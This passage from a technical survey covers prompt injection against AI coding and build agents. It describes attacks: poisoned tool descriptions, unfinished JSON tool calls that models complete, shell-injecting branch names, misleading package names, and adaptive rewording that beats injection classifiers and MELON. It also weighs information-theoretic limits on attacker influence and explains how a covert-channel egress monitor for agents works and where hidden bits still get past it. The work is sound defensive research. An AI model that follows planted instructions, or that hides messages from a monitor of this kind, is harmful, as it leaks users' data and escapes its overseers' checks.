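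This suggests that strict naming rules help, but the comparison is limited. In a separate test of wordings, a description that only directed the agent to the logging tool worked at best 12.4% of the time. The best rate rose to 66.8% when the description also included when to make the call, a reason such as compliance, and a claim that the step was mandatory. Much of the description's advantage may therefore come from its length. Hu and colleagues put only the short reference in the name fields, so they did not measure what a longer instruction would do there. A default value may not be restricted at all, since a parameter that accepts text can have any string as its default.

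The full description also worked on GPT-5, a newer model, which made the extra call in every run on three of the five servers. On the other two, it never produced any valid tool call. Filtering malicious descriptions is difficult because benign ones also include instructions on when to use a tool. One detector flagged 91% of the malicious descriptions and 86% of the benign ones.

### Unfinished JSON

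Zenity Labs' *Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents* describes attacks that exploit a language model's tendency to continue patterns, so an attacker may not need a sentence that reads as an order.

When an agent calls a tool, the model typically writes JSON containing the tool's name and arguments. An attacker can plant the start of a similar call in data the agent reads, such as a fragment that names an email tool and gives the attacker's address as the recipient but leaves the message empty. The fragment does nothing by itself, because the software executes only the calls that the model writes. But the model may continue the pattern in its own output and fill in the message from whatever else is in its context window, producing a valid call that sends private information to the attacker.

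Zenity Labs calls this schema exploitation. In a variant called argument exploitation, the attacker plants a value with punctuation that ends the intended argument and begins a command. In workflow exploitation, the attacker supplies a sequence of steps in a structured format, and the agent treats the steps as its plan.

Zenity Labs reports working examples on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but gives no success rates, so it's unclear whether an unfinished record works better than asking for the same call directly. One of its recommendations is to reject any field that a tool's definition doesn't list. That would stop invented fields, but the email call above could still pass because it uses only permitted fields, with one value chosen by the attacker.

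### Names that reach a shell

Argument exploitation resembles an older flaw that doesn't involve a language model. A step in a GitHub workflow can insert a branch name into a command before the shell reads it. Git forbids spaces in branch names but allows dollar signs, brackets and semicolons, which a shell can interpret as part of the command. A stranger who picks the right branch name can run a program inside the workflow. If the workflow also holds an agent's keys, the stranger can steal them without the agent reading anything.

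The shell flaw has a reliable fix, though from the outside it can look just like prompt injection, since a stranger's branch name leads to a leaked key. In its documentation, GitHub advises developers to store the name in an environment variable, a named value that the shell can handle as data if the script quotes it properly. Storing the title this way would not have protected Cline's agent, because the model would still have read it in the same stream of tokens as its instructions.

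An agent can also reintroduce the shell flaw by copying an unusual file name into a command without quoting it. This is the same mistake a careless programmer makes, not a case of the model following an instruction.

### Names that lead to the wrong package

Suppose the log tail in the running example ends with an error because Python cannot find a module, a file of code that the program needs. The error is accurate, and the agent sensibly installs the missing package. If an attacker has already registered a package under the name the agent chooses, installing it can run the attacker's code.

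The closest measurements come from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026). Bagmar and Saraf asked agents to set up Python projects containing various traps, using nine combinations of a model and the software around it. For each type of misleading name, they tested every combination on ten packages, three times each. They counted a run as a failure if the agent tried to install the wrong package, even if it then warned the user, because the attacker's code could already have run.

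The agents caught nearly all obvious misspellings. They did worse with package names that differed from real ones only by a hyphen or dot, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core". Cursor tried to install the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 11 runs, Haiku 4.5 in 7 and Opus 4.8 in none.

Those names came from the project's own documentation. In another test, Bagmar and Saraf put the bad recommendation, to install a certain package, in an error message. The agents refused in all ten runs for each of the nine combinations. They noticed that the package was missing from the project's dependency list and that the project already contained the module.

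Khan's title imitated an error message that ordered an installation, and Claude obeyed it every time. Tenet's forged errors also led agents to install packages. Bagmar and Saraf's conclusion that every agent treats an unsolicited installation order in program output as suspicious is therefore too broad. The agents that Khan and Tenet tested may have had no dependency list that conflicted with the request.

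An error that only names a missing module contains no recommendation for the agent to distrust. The agent has to work out which package to install, and it can easily get this wrong because modules and packages often have different names. For example, the module "sklearn" belongs to the package "scikit-learn". Bagmar and Saraf report that a separate, outdated package called "sklearn" still gets 1.7 million downloads a month from developers who want "scikit-learn". They did not test errors that only name a missing module.

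An attacker who contributes code could exploit this confusion by importing a module that doesn't exist and registering a package under its name. The attacker can already run code in the build, but would benefit from this if the agent has access that the build lacks.

Models also invent package names even when no attacker is involved. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five models to programming questions. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and 104 nonexistent names appeared in answers from all five. An attacker can prompt the models to find these names and register them, without altering any signal that the victim's agent reads.

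Few people seem to have done so yet, as only about 1% of the invented names had an owner within six months. But at least 23 names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, and someone registered another with malware after Churilov's tests.

Models do not install every package named in their input. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a test in which users directly requested ten made-up packages. The coding model proposed one by its requested name, gave similar but still suspect names for three, and used real packages for the other six.

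Even with the correct name, an agent can install the wrong code if it downloads from the wrong place. Bagmar and Saraf wrote project instructions that sent agents to an untrusted package registry on the local machine. Only Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught this reliably, in ten of ten runs, while the same model in GitHub's Copilot caught it in 9 of 30. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a related flaw in four coding agents that let a repository's owner replace a plugin with malicious code even though the user had pinned the plugin to one version.

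Bagmar and Saraf found that an ordinary program could close most of the gap by checking each package's name, source and version before installation. The program doesn't have to determine whether any text is an instruction, so an attacker can't use persuasive wording to get past the check.

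## How is an attacker's influence through a signal measured?

An attacker's influence is usually measured in bits, based on how many different outcomes the attacker can choose between. One bit is a choice between two outcomes, two bits are a choice among four, and each further bit doubles the number. The success rates in LogJack and GitInject hold only for particular models and wordings. An upper limit in bits depends only on the signal's format, so it holds for any model and any wording. But it doesn't measure how likely an attack is to work or how much damage it would do.

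### From surprise to capacity

Information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, treats any path from a sender to a receiver as a channel. Here the attacker is the sender and chooses X, and the agent is the receiver and reads a value Y.

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) explains information through surprise, which is −log2 p for an outcome with probability p. Suppose a build succeeds nine times in ten. A success then has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a failure 3.32 bits. The average surprise, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is called the entropy and written H(Y). Here it is 0.47 bits. If success and failure were equally likely, it would be 1 bit.

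Some of the uncertainty about Y may have nothing to do with the attacker. The conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the attacker's choice, so it measures the noise in the channel. Subtracting it from the entropy gives the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The mutual information equals the value's entropy if the attacker's choice fully determines the value, since there is no noise, and it is zero if the choice has no effect, since noise then accounts for all of the entropy.

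Mutual information also depends on how often the attacker makes each choice. Capacity is the highest mutual information possible across all frequencies of those choices. This worst-case measure is the right one for security because the attacker controls the frequencies.

For a field with N possible values, the capacity is at most log2 N bits per use. The mutual information is H(Y) minus a noise term that is never negative, so it can't exceed H(Y). H(Y), the average surprise, reaches its maximum of log2 N when all N values are equally likely. An uneven distribution has a lower average because its most surprising values are rare. An attacker can reach the limit only if the field is noiseless and the attacker can produce every value.

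Some agent designs already use this rule. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) ranks data types by capacity, from true-or-false values at the bottom, through fixed lists, to text strings. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small programming language for agents, applies the rule to endorsement, which means deliberately treating a piece of untrusted data as trusted. If a program endorses only values from a fixed list of n, each endorsement should let through at most log2 n bits of the attacker's choice. The programmer has to fix the list in advance, because a list that can change while the program runs has no fixed n. The bound has not yet been formally proved for this construction, and no such bound applies to open strings such as account numbers.

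### The build record in bits

The rule gives a limit for each field of the build record.

| Field | Possible values | Limit in bits | What the attacker can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | 4 | 2 | 1, if the attacker's code can choose only success or failure |
| Exit code | 256 | 8 | 8 |
| Duration | 2^32 | 32 | much less, because of time limits and noise |
| Commit hash | 2^160 | 160 | as many bits as the attacker can afford to search for |
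| Branch name | 64^100 | 600 | about 600 |
| Failing test's file name | 256^255 | 2,040 | about 2,037 on Linux, which forbids two of the 256 byte values |
| Log tail | 256^4,096 | 32,768 | less, if the program's own text takes up part of it |

Leaving out the commit hash, the limits add up to 35,450 bits. The log tail accounts for 92% of that, while the status, exit code and duration together account for 42 bits. Removing the three free-text fields would therefore remove nearly all of the capacity. The limits for text also count many strings that no attacker would want, since most combinations of 4,096 bytes are gibberish. They don't measure whether a model can decode the bits it receives.

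Adding up the bits in each field can count the same influence twice. Because GitHub derives success or failure from the exit code, an attacker can't choose the two fields independently. The attacker has only 256 combinations to choose from, so the two fields together carry 8 bits, not the 10 that adding them would give.

### Choosing part of a commit hash

The commit hash is 160 bits long, but an attacker can control its bits only by trial and error. Each attempt produces an effectively random hash, so the chance that k particular bits all match the attacker's chosen values is 1 in 2^k, and getting a match takes about 2^k attempts on average.

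Suppose the attacker's computer can try ten million hashes a second. Choosing 16 bits of a hash (four hexadecimal digits) takes about 65,000 attempts and less than a hundredth of a second. Choosing 32 bits takes about seven minutes, 40 bits about 30 hours, and 64 bits more than 50,000 years.

The attacker can avoid most of this work by spreading a message over several commits. Choosing 40 bits in one commit hash takes about 1.1 trillion attempts, while choosing 8 bits in each of five hashes takes about 1,300 in total. However, the agent then has to see all five hashes and combine them.

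### Timing and order

The duration field can also carry much less information in practice than its format allows. If the build service records whole seconds and stops any build after an hour, the field can take about 3,600 values, which is 11.8 bits. If machine load also shifts the recorded time by up to half a minute in either direction, the attacker has to keep the intended durations a minute apart, which leaves about 60 distinguishable values, or 5.9 bits.

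Sending information through a timing channel takes time, so Moskowitz and Kang measure its capacity per unit of time. They divide the mutual information by the average time a symbol takes, then find how often to use each symbol to get the highest rate. For example, suppose an attacker can make a build last exactly one minute or exactly two. If the attacker uses both equally often, each build sends 1 bit and takes 1.5 minutes on average, so the rate is 0.667 bits a minute. Using the short build about 62% of the time sends only 0.96 bits per build but cuts the average time to 1.38 minutes, which raises the rate to the channel's capacity of 0.694 bits a minute.

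A list can carry information in its order even if the attacker wrote none of its items. Suppose a record names ten failing tests in the order in which they failed, and the attacker can control that order. Ten tests have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders, so the order could carry log2(10!), or about 21.8 bits, almost three times as much as the exit code. Every one of these orders would pass a check that compared each name with a list of known tests.

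### Why later steps cannot add information

An agent may do a great deal with a record after reading it, such as summarizing the log, forming a theory about the fault and running hundreds of commands. None of this can increase the information about the attacker's choice. This is the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on the attacker's choice X only through the record Y, then:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

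The proof uses two equal expressions for the information that Y and Z together carry about X, I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) and I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Once the record Y is known, Z reveals nothing more about the attacker's choice X, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero. I(X;Y|Z) can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y). So if two of the attacker's choices produce the same record, nothing the agent does later can depend on which one the attacker made.

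If an attacker can influence only the status and everything else is fixed, the attacker can choose among at most four courses of action, however long the agent then works. Any of the four could still be destructive, because the inequality limits only how many there are. The agent's plan and permissions determine what each one does.

The inequality no longer helps if the attacker has a second path to the agent. Khan's issue title had about 200 characters, so at 8 bits per character it could carry at most about 1,600 bits. But the package that it made Cline's agent install could be any size, so the title's length did not limit what the attacker could do. To apply the inequality to a whole system, a designer has to count every later download and query that an outsider can influence.

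### Which output to measure

A low number of bits can also come from measuring the wrong output. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that checks text passing between the parts of an AI system. The gate compares each sentence with 20 known attack phrases, then blocks the text, cuts it to its first two sentences or passes it on unchanged. The paper proves that the choice among these three actions carries at most log2 3 (about 1.6) bits about the text, but this limit doesn't apply to the text that the gate passes on.

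The proof is correct, but it covers only the gate's decision. When the gate passes a text, the next model reads all of it, so a log tail that passes unchanged can still carry up to 32,768 bits. In the researchers' tests, attacks reworded to avoid the listed phrases succeeded against GPT-5 67% of the time, with or without the gate.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) places a limit on the model's output, specifically its requests for tools. The software compares each request with a declared set of capabilities, such as reading a file or contacting another machine, and refuses any request outside the set. Ten declared capabilities plus refusal give eleven possible results, so one request carries at most log2 11 bits, or about 3.5. A sequence of eight requests has about 214 million possible results, so it carries at most about 27.7 bits.

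These figures cover only which capability each request uses. A request to contact another machine also names the machine and may include a message. If the software passes those details on, they add more bits, and an attacker may care more about the address than the capability. A useful measurement therefore has to include everything that crosses the boundary.

An attacker's influence is often worth measuring both on what enters the agent's prompt and on what the agent then does. If an agent reads the full log tail but can only merge or reject a change, an attacker may be able to determine thousands of bits of its input but at most one bit of its behaviour per change. If the agent can write any shell command, the one-bit limit no longer applies.

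### From leaked secrets to unwanted control

Security researchers first used these measures for secrecy, to find out how much a program's public output reveals about its secret input. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, apply them to integrity, which concerns data that people are not supposed to be able to alter. They call their measure contamination. It is the amount of information about untrusted inputs that someone can learn from the trusted inputs and outputs. Its formula is the same as the one for leakage, with different labels:

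Leakage = I(secret inputs; public outputs | public inputs)

Contamination = I(untrusted inputs; trusted outputs | trusted inputs)

The part after the bar is what the observer already knows. Clarkson and Schneider show why this knowledge matters with a program that takes one trusted bit and one untrusted bit and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both inputs are random, an observer who sees only the output learns nothing about the untrusted bit. But an observer who also knows the trusted bit can work out the untrusted one, so the contamination is 1 bit.

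An agent's trusted inputs include the user's request. One user might want a change merged if the tests pass, while another might want an alert in that case. Someone who sees that the agent merged a change has to know the request to work out what the build record contained.

If a program outputs an untrusted value alongside a trusted one, its output is contaminated even if the reader ignores the untrusted value. By this measure, a log with a planted command is contaminated even if the agent ignores the command. To find out whether the attacker influenced the agent, an investigator has to measure the contamination of the agent's actions.

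An attacker can also do harm by removing information. Clarkson and Schneider call this suppression and measure it separately, as the information about the correct output that fails to reach the reader. For example, an attacker could print 4,096 bytes of junk at the end of a build, pushing the real error out of the log tail. If the junk is random noise that the attacker didn't choose, it may convey nothing from the attacker, but the agent still loses the error message. A false status can both convey information from the attacker and suppress the true result, since the attacker determines the value that replaces it. Branch steering often depends on suppression, because a plan would normally take the right branch if the agent saw the true value.

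### Harmless influence and real control

Almost any useful program lets outsiders influence it to some extent. Taint analysis, an older method of tracking untrusted data, records only whether the data reached a sensitive point, so it can't distinguish a small, intended influence from a takeover.

*Measuring channel capacity to distinguish undue influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) proposed a measure of an attacker's influence. Clarkson and Schneider describe it as the logarithm of the number of different outputs that the attacker can cause. For a program without randomness whose other inputs are fixed, this equals the contamination in a single run.

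Suppose a simple network server reads the type of a request and jumps to one of eight routines its programmer wrote for that purpose. The sender has only 3 bits of influence over where the program goes next, and the programmer intended every destination. Now suppose a flaw lets the sender overwrite the whole 32-bit address the program will jump to. The sender then has up to 32 bits of influence and can pick destinations the programmer never intended. Taint analysis would flag both cases, but measuring influence in bits distinguishes them.

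The comparison also applies to agents. An agent that reads a status and chooses among three planned steps gives an outsider at most 1.6 bits of influence over its next step. An agent that runs any command recommended in a log gives the outsider far more. But a low figure doesn't make an agent safe, because if one of the three steps deletes a database, the outsider may still be able to trigger it.

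Measuring this influence exactly is much harder for a language model than for a small program. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, describes an agent as a randomized function of the developer's instructions, the user's request, an untrusted observation and the application's policy. Feeding the agent every possible observation and recording how often each output occurs would give an exact measurement, but a log tail has 2^32,768 possible values, too many to test.

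*GIF* (2026) proposes a local measure instead. Inside a model, each piece of text becomes a list of numbers called an embedding. The method calculates the mutual information between the model's output and small changes to the embeddings of one part of the input. This can help show which part of a prompt an output depends on. It's less suited to estimating an attacker's full influence, because an attacker can replace the text entirely rather than change it slightly.

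### What accumulates over a hundred builds

The limits so far are for one record. If the attacker can trigger 100 builds and the agent remembers them all, the limits can add up. The exit codes could carry 800 bits, which is enough for 100 characters of text. The log tails could carry almost 3.3 million bits. If the attacker can choose only success or failure, the statuses could carry 100 bits.

Within one session, an agent can combine information from several records without a special memory system, because earlier tool outputs stay in the prompt. Between sessions, the agent may save notes or summaries that it reads later. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that untrusted input can affect an agent when it is reused in later steps or sessions. Checking each record separately, just before the agent acts on it, could therefore miss a message that the attacker has spread over many records.

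Adding up the records gives only an upper limit, though. Clarkson and Schneider show this with a program that reveals selected bits of an untrusted value. The first run reveals the last bit, and the second reveals the last two. Separately, the runs reveal 1 and 2 bits, but together they reveal only 2, because both include the last bit. The untrusted value in this example stays the same between runs. An attacker who chooses a new value for every build could come closer to the full sum.

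An attacker's influence also depends on what the agent remembers. Suppose the agent keeps only the number of failures in the last 100 builds. That number has 101 possible values, so it can carry at most 6.7 bits, even though the individual results could have carried 100. By the data-processing inequality, later sessions can't recover the lost detail unless they can read the old records again.

### When capacity misleads

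Capacity measures how fast a sender can communicate over a long period, so it can fail to reflect a short message that arrives early.

Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a noiseless channel that gets slower with every use. The first bit takes 1 tick (their unit of time), the second takes 2, the third 4, and the nth 2^(n−1), so sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks. The average rate is n/(2^n − 1) bits per tick, which falls towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. But the sender can transmit any 4-bit message in 15 ticks without error. In another of their examples, a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

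They therefore propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. The criterion is whether a system can tolerate a message of a given length, arriving within a given time and with a given fidelity (accuracy). Each system's designer sets these limits and can tighten them if the information becomes more sensitive.

The criterion suits agents better than capacity does, because an attacker may need only one harmful action. For an agent that merges a change if the tests pass, the length is 1 bit and the time is one build. If the attacker controls the exit code, the fidelity is close to 100%.

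Even low fidelity may be enough. Suppose an attacker sends either an ordinary log or one with a planted command. The agent runs that command 52.5% of the time when it is present, as GPT-4o did in LogJack under the active prompt, and never otherwise. This is what information theorists call a Z-channel, in which one of two symbols always arrives correctly and the other sometimes turns into it. If q is the chance that the planted command has no effect, the capacity is:

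C = log2(1 + (1 − q) × q^(q/(1 − q)))

With q at 0.475, this gives about 0.34 bits per log. A long message would be slow to send at that rate, but the attacker wants the command to run, and it runs more than half the time.

### The Orange Book thresholds

The best-known numerical limits for covert channels come from the US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which security specialists call the Orange Book. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* contains three figures:

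- A rate above 100 bits per second is "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.
- A maximum rate below 1 bit per second is acceptable in most applications.
- Systems should, where possible, be able to audit the use of channels that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

The chapter calls these rates bandwidths. Moskowitz and Kang object that bandwidth is the range of frequencies in a continuous signal, and that the correct term for these rates is capacity.

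The figures were a compromise between security and performance, since slowing a covert channel often slows the system for its legitimate users too. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, they were never binding. The 100-bit figure was based on teletype terminals, and some later hardware channels carried thousands of bits per second. Millen also doubts that a slow channel is safe, because a system's most valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at 1 bit per second.

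The thresholds also work poorly for an agent that reads build records. If a project produces one record every ten minutes, all the fields except the commit hash can together carry at most about 59 bits per second. This is below the Orange Book's "high" level, even though the log tail has room for several paragraphs of instructions. The status field alone can carry at most 1 bit every five minutes, far below the level at which the guideline recommends being able to audit a channel. A single false "success" in that field could still get an untested change merged.

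## What does filtering remove?

A designer can filter a machine signal by judging what its text means and removing whatever looks like an instruction, or by reducing the number of different records the agent could receive, without judging their meaning. The first method stops most known attacks, but attackers who can test against it often find wording that gets through. The second sets a limit that no wording can change, but it also removes text that the agent may need.

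### Classifiers and instruction strippers

An injection classifier is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It reads each tool result and blocks those it rates as malicious. The guardrails that missed nearly all of LogJack's planted commands are injection classifiers.

Blocking whole tool results can make an agent nearly useless. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) tested a classifier on AgentDojo, the benchmark with imitation tools. The classifier stopped every attack on GPT-4o, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69% to 7%.

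An instruction stripper deletes only the suspicious words and passes on the rest. CommandSans deletes each token it classifies as part of an instruction to an AI system. It cut attack success against GPT-4o from 35% to 3% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Das and colleagues chose a labelling model too small to follow instructions, so that an attacker can't order it to let a text through.

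CommandSans keeps instructions addressed to people, which could be a serious gap for machine signals. A "resolution" in an error report reads like advice to a developer, so CommandSans may well leave it in. It also gave little protection on questions about code, where attack success fell from 35.5% to 33% at best. There, it deleted the planted instructions but left the accompanying malicious code.

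*PISanitizer* (2025) removes instructions without trying to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. It reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 48% to 3%. In 11 of the 13 cases where it made the agent less useful, it had removed an instruction that the task required. An agent that repairs builds would probably have this problem often, because genuine error messages also recommend repairs.

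Some filters use a full language model to rewrite each tool result, but an attacker can try to hijack that model too. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a check against this in a system called Soft Instruction Control. The system adds a harmless test instruction, about cleaning windows, to the text before the rewrite. If that instruction remains afterwards, the system treats the rewrite as failed and stops the agent.

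*SPILLWAY* (2026) avoids the problem by using fixed rules instead of a model. However, one of its rules matches the template that a benchmark wraps around its attacks, and a real attacker has no reason to use that template.

### Attackers who adapt

As with LogJack, low success rates for fixed attacks may not hold against an attacker who can revise the text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of whose original papers reported attack success near zero. Against classifiers, they used a language model to write variations of an attack. Their software tested each variation and gave the model the classifier's confidence score, which the model used to write better variations.

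This search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts did not look hostile. One resembled a company policy that required staff to log calendar changes by deleting a certain file. A classifier strict enough to block such sentences would also block many genuine ones.

The search had an advantage because it could see a confidence score, which real attackers may not. But an attacker can run an open-source classifier privately and see its score. People also beat the classifiers by hand, producing hundreds of successful attacks across the four classifiers in a competition with more than 500 participants.

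Nasr and colleagues also attacked defences that rely on a secret test. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON flags the results as containing an injection. The search beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did, because the planted text could then include an exception for summaries.

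### Later tests

An exact replication is hard to do. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, explain that most researchers do not share their attack code or models, for fear of misuse. Other groups have used different attackers, and their results mostly agree with those of Nasr and colleagues:

- Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, built a rewriting model that cut attack success on AgentDojo to 0%. When they let an attacker adapt over ten rounds, the rate rose to 30% on one part of the benchmark. PromptArmor, an older stripper, reached 75.5% on the same test, mostly because of planted text that resembled trusted metadata.
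- Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a model to write attacks by rewarding it for successes. They found leading defences still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.
- In *CAITLYN* (2026), an attacker who could read a filter's rules had five attempts to rewrite each of 113 blocked attacks. The attacker got 38 through. Another 50 were impossible to disguise, because they had to contain a fixed string that the rules recognized.

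In the most recent test, by Kurakin and colleagues, 16 cooperating AI agents searched for attacks on 100 scenarios, making up to 320 attempts at each. The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attacks in 66 scenarios, while three Chinese open-weight models each withstood them in one. Within the first 150 attempts, three weaker Gemini attackers never beat Gemini 4 Argon, but the strongest beat it in 13 scenarios, so a defence that works against current attackers may fail against better ones.

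This result concerns the models themselves, because the researchers had turned off the separate filters around Gemini. In a smaller test with the filters on, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 99 in 100 without filters. The filters may have helped, but the smaller test also used a weaker attacker and at most 25 attempts. Its goals were openly harmful, which may be enough to make a model refuse, while the main test used harmless goals.

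Classifiers still have some value. Nasr and colleagues recommend them as one layer, since they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

### How many bits a meaning filter leaves

Even a very strict classifier barely reduces a field's capacity, because each halving of the number of permitted texts removes only one bit. A classifier that rejected 99.9% of all possible log tails would remove about 10 of the 32,768 bits. A classifier helps only if it rejects nearly all the texts that would work on the agent, and an adaptive attacker tests whether it does.

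One defence in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of text planted in security logs, replaces suspicious phrases in the log with a "filtered" mark. Another limits the model's output to one of three verdicts and one of three prewritten recommendations. Whatever the log contains, the model can produce only nine different outputs, which carry at most about 3.2 bits of information.

### Reducing the build record

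The limits for the seven fields of the build record add up to 35,610 bits, including the commit hash. Several simple steps reduce this total, some far more than others.

**Length limits** remove the most bits of any filter that leaves text. Cutting the log tail from 4,096 bytes to 256 removes 30,720 bits, but the remaining 2,048 bits can still hold an issue title like Khan's.

**Character allow-lists** reject every character not on a list. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the example of a phone number field that accepts only digits and hyphens. Those 11 symbols carry at most 3.5 bits per character instead of 8. A log also needs letters, and a list of 64 symbols (letters, digits, the space and the hyphen) allows 6 bits per character, which reduces the 256-character log from 2,048 bits to 1,536. An attacker can still write ordinary sentences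 with these symbols, but can't forge a new log line or a markdown heading.

**Unicode normalization** removes encoding differences that a reader can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Each "é" can hide one bit this way, and a 255-byte file name has room for 85 such bits. Normalization converts both versions to the same one. It doesn't change the visible words or affect plain English letters. It also leaves a Cyrillic "о" distinct from the Latin "o", so a designer has to replace look-alike letters separately.

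**Canonical JSON** fixes the order of keys and the spacing between them. Seven keys have 5,040 possible orders, so their order could carry 12.3 bits if an attacker controlled it. Usually the build service controls it, in which case canonical JSON removes nothing the attacker could use. Canonical JSON keeps the order of items in a list because that order may be meaningful. A designer therefore also has to sort a list of ten failing tests to remove the 21.8 bits its order can carry.

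**Rounding** replaces a number with one of a few ranges. If the record gives a build's duration as one of eight ranges, the field carries at most 3 bits, however precisely the attacker controls it. Unlike machine noise, a fixed list of ranges gives a limit the designer can rely on.

**Opaque identifiers** replace a string with a label with no content, such as "branch A". A separate program stores the real name and uses it when the agent calls a tool. The program should assign labels in a fixed sequence. If it computed them from the name, an attacker could try names until the label contained the desired digits, as with the commit hash.

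The table compares two versions of the record. The first keeps readable text, and the second keeps only what an agent might need to decide whether to rerun a build or alert someone.

| Field | Original limit in bits | With short text | With least detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | 2 | 2 | 1 (success or not) |
| Exit code | 8 | 8 | 0 (left out) |
| Duration | 32 | 12 (whole seconds, up to an hour) | 3 (eight ranges) |
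| Commit hash | 160 | 28 (seven digits) | 0 (opaque identifier) |
| Branch name | 600 | 384 (64 characters) | 0 (opaque identifier) |
| Failing test's file name | 2,040 | 384 (64 characters) | 9 (one of 512 known tests) |
| Log tail | 32,768 | 1,536 (256 characters) | 6 (one of 64 known error types) |
| Total | 35,610 | 2,354 | 19 |

The short-text version removes 93% of the bits, but its log field still has room for about 40 words. The other version leaves only 19 bits, which can't hold a sentence, but an agent also can't use them to diagnose an unfamiliar error. If the agent opens the full log to diagnose it, the 19-bit limit no longer applies.

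The zeros apply to a single record. Over many builds, an attacker could send one bit per build by reusing an old branch or creating a new one, since the agent would see whether the label had appeared before.

### Active wardens

The idea behind the last column is older than language models. In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. A passive warden only decides whether to deliver each letter, much as a classifier does. An active warden also rewrites the letters, which destroys a code hidden in the spacing or the choice of synonyms. Security researchers later applied this to internet traffic, where an active warden reduces each message to the least detail its receiver needs, for example by setting unused bits in a packet's header to zero.

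A designer therefore has to know what the receiver needs. This is fairly easy when the receiver is a program that reads three fields, but much harder when it is an agent that investigates faults, because nobody knows in advance which line of the log will matter.

### Metere's monitor

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, built and measured something close to an active warden for AI agents. It checks outgoing messages to stop a hijacked agent from hiding secrets in ordinary-looking text. Text passes through ten stages, the first of which removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts JSON keys in a fixed order. Later stages remove repeated spaces, replace synonyms with a standard word and control when messages leave. The monitor also estimates how many hidden bits each message could carry, and can delay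 or block messages once a destination has used up its allowance.

To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hid random bits in messages and others that tried to recover them afterwards, then measured the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits. With the default settings, the monitor reduced it to zero for bits hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters and key order. Bits hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and encoded blocks of data got through because the monitor only logged them. With every stage active, the mutual information fell to zero for these as well.

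Zero here means that Metere's own decoders recovered nothing. The visible text still reaches its destination, so an encoding Metere did not try could work. Metere also acknowledges that one bit always remains, because the agent can choose whether to send a message.

An agent can hide bits in the order of a batch of images, so the monitor sorts them by a hash of their contents. An attacker who can alter the images slightly could still try variants until the hashes sort into the desired order. With four images, this would take about 24 attempts on average. Metere's conclusion that sorting leaves the attacker no freedom is therefore too strong, even for this channel, which the monitor covers.

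The monitor's best results would also matter less for incoming signals. Invisible characters and spacing mainly help a sender and receiver who share a secret code, and an attacker usually doesn't share one with someone else's agent. The attacker relies on ordinary words, which the stages in Metere's default settings preserve by design.

### A limit on what filters can catch

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt. They consider users who want harmful output, not text planted in tool results, but the filter has the same task of recognizing harmful input before the model reads it. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

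- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise, the authors argue, people could use the filter in place of the model.
- The model is one that the researchers have specially constructed to find and obey hidden messages.
- Innocent prompts have high entropy, meaning that they vary a great deal.

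The filter must also accept innocent prompts with high probability, since a filter that rejected everything would trivially succeed.

The puzzle uses a number n, the product of two secret primes p and q. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time, to get r^(2^t) mod n. As far as anyone knows, the solver has to do the squarings one after another. The creator knows p and q and can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation short.

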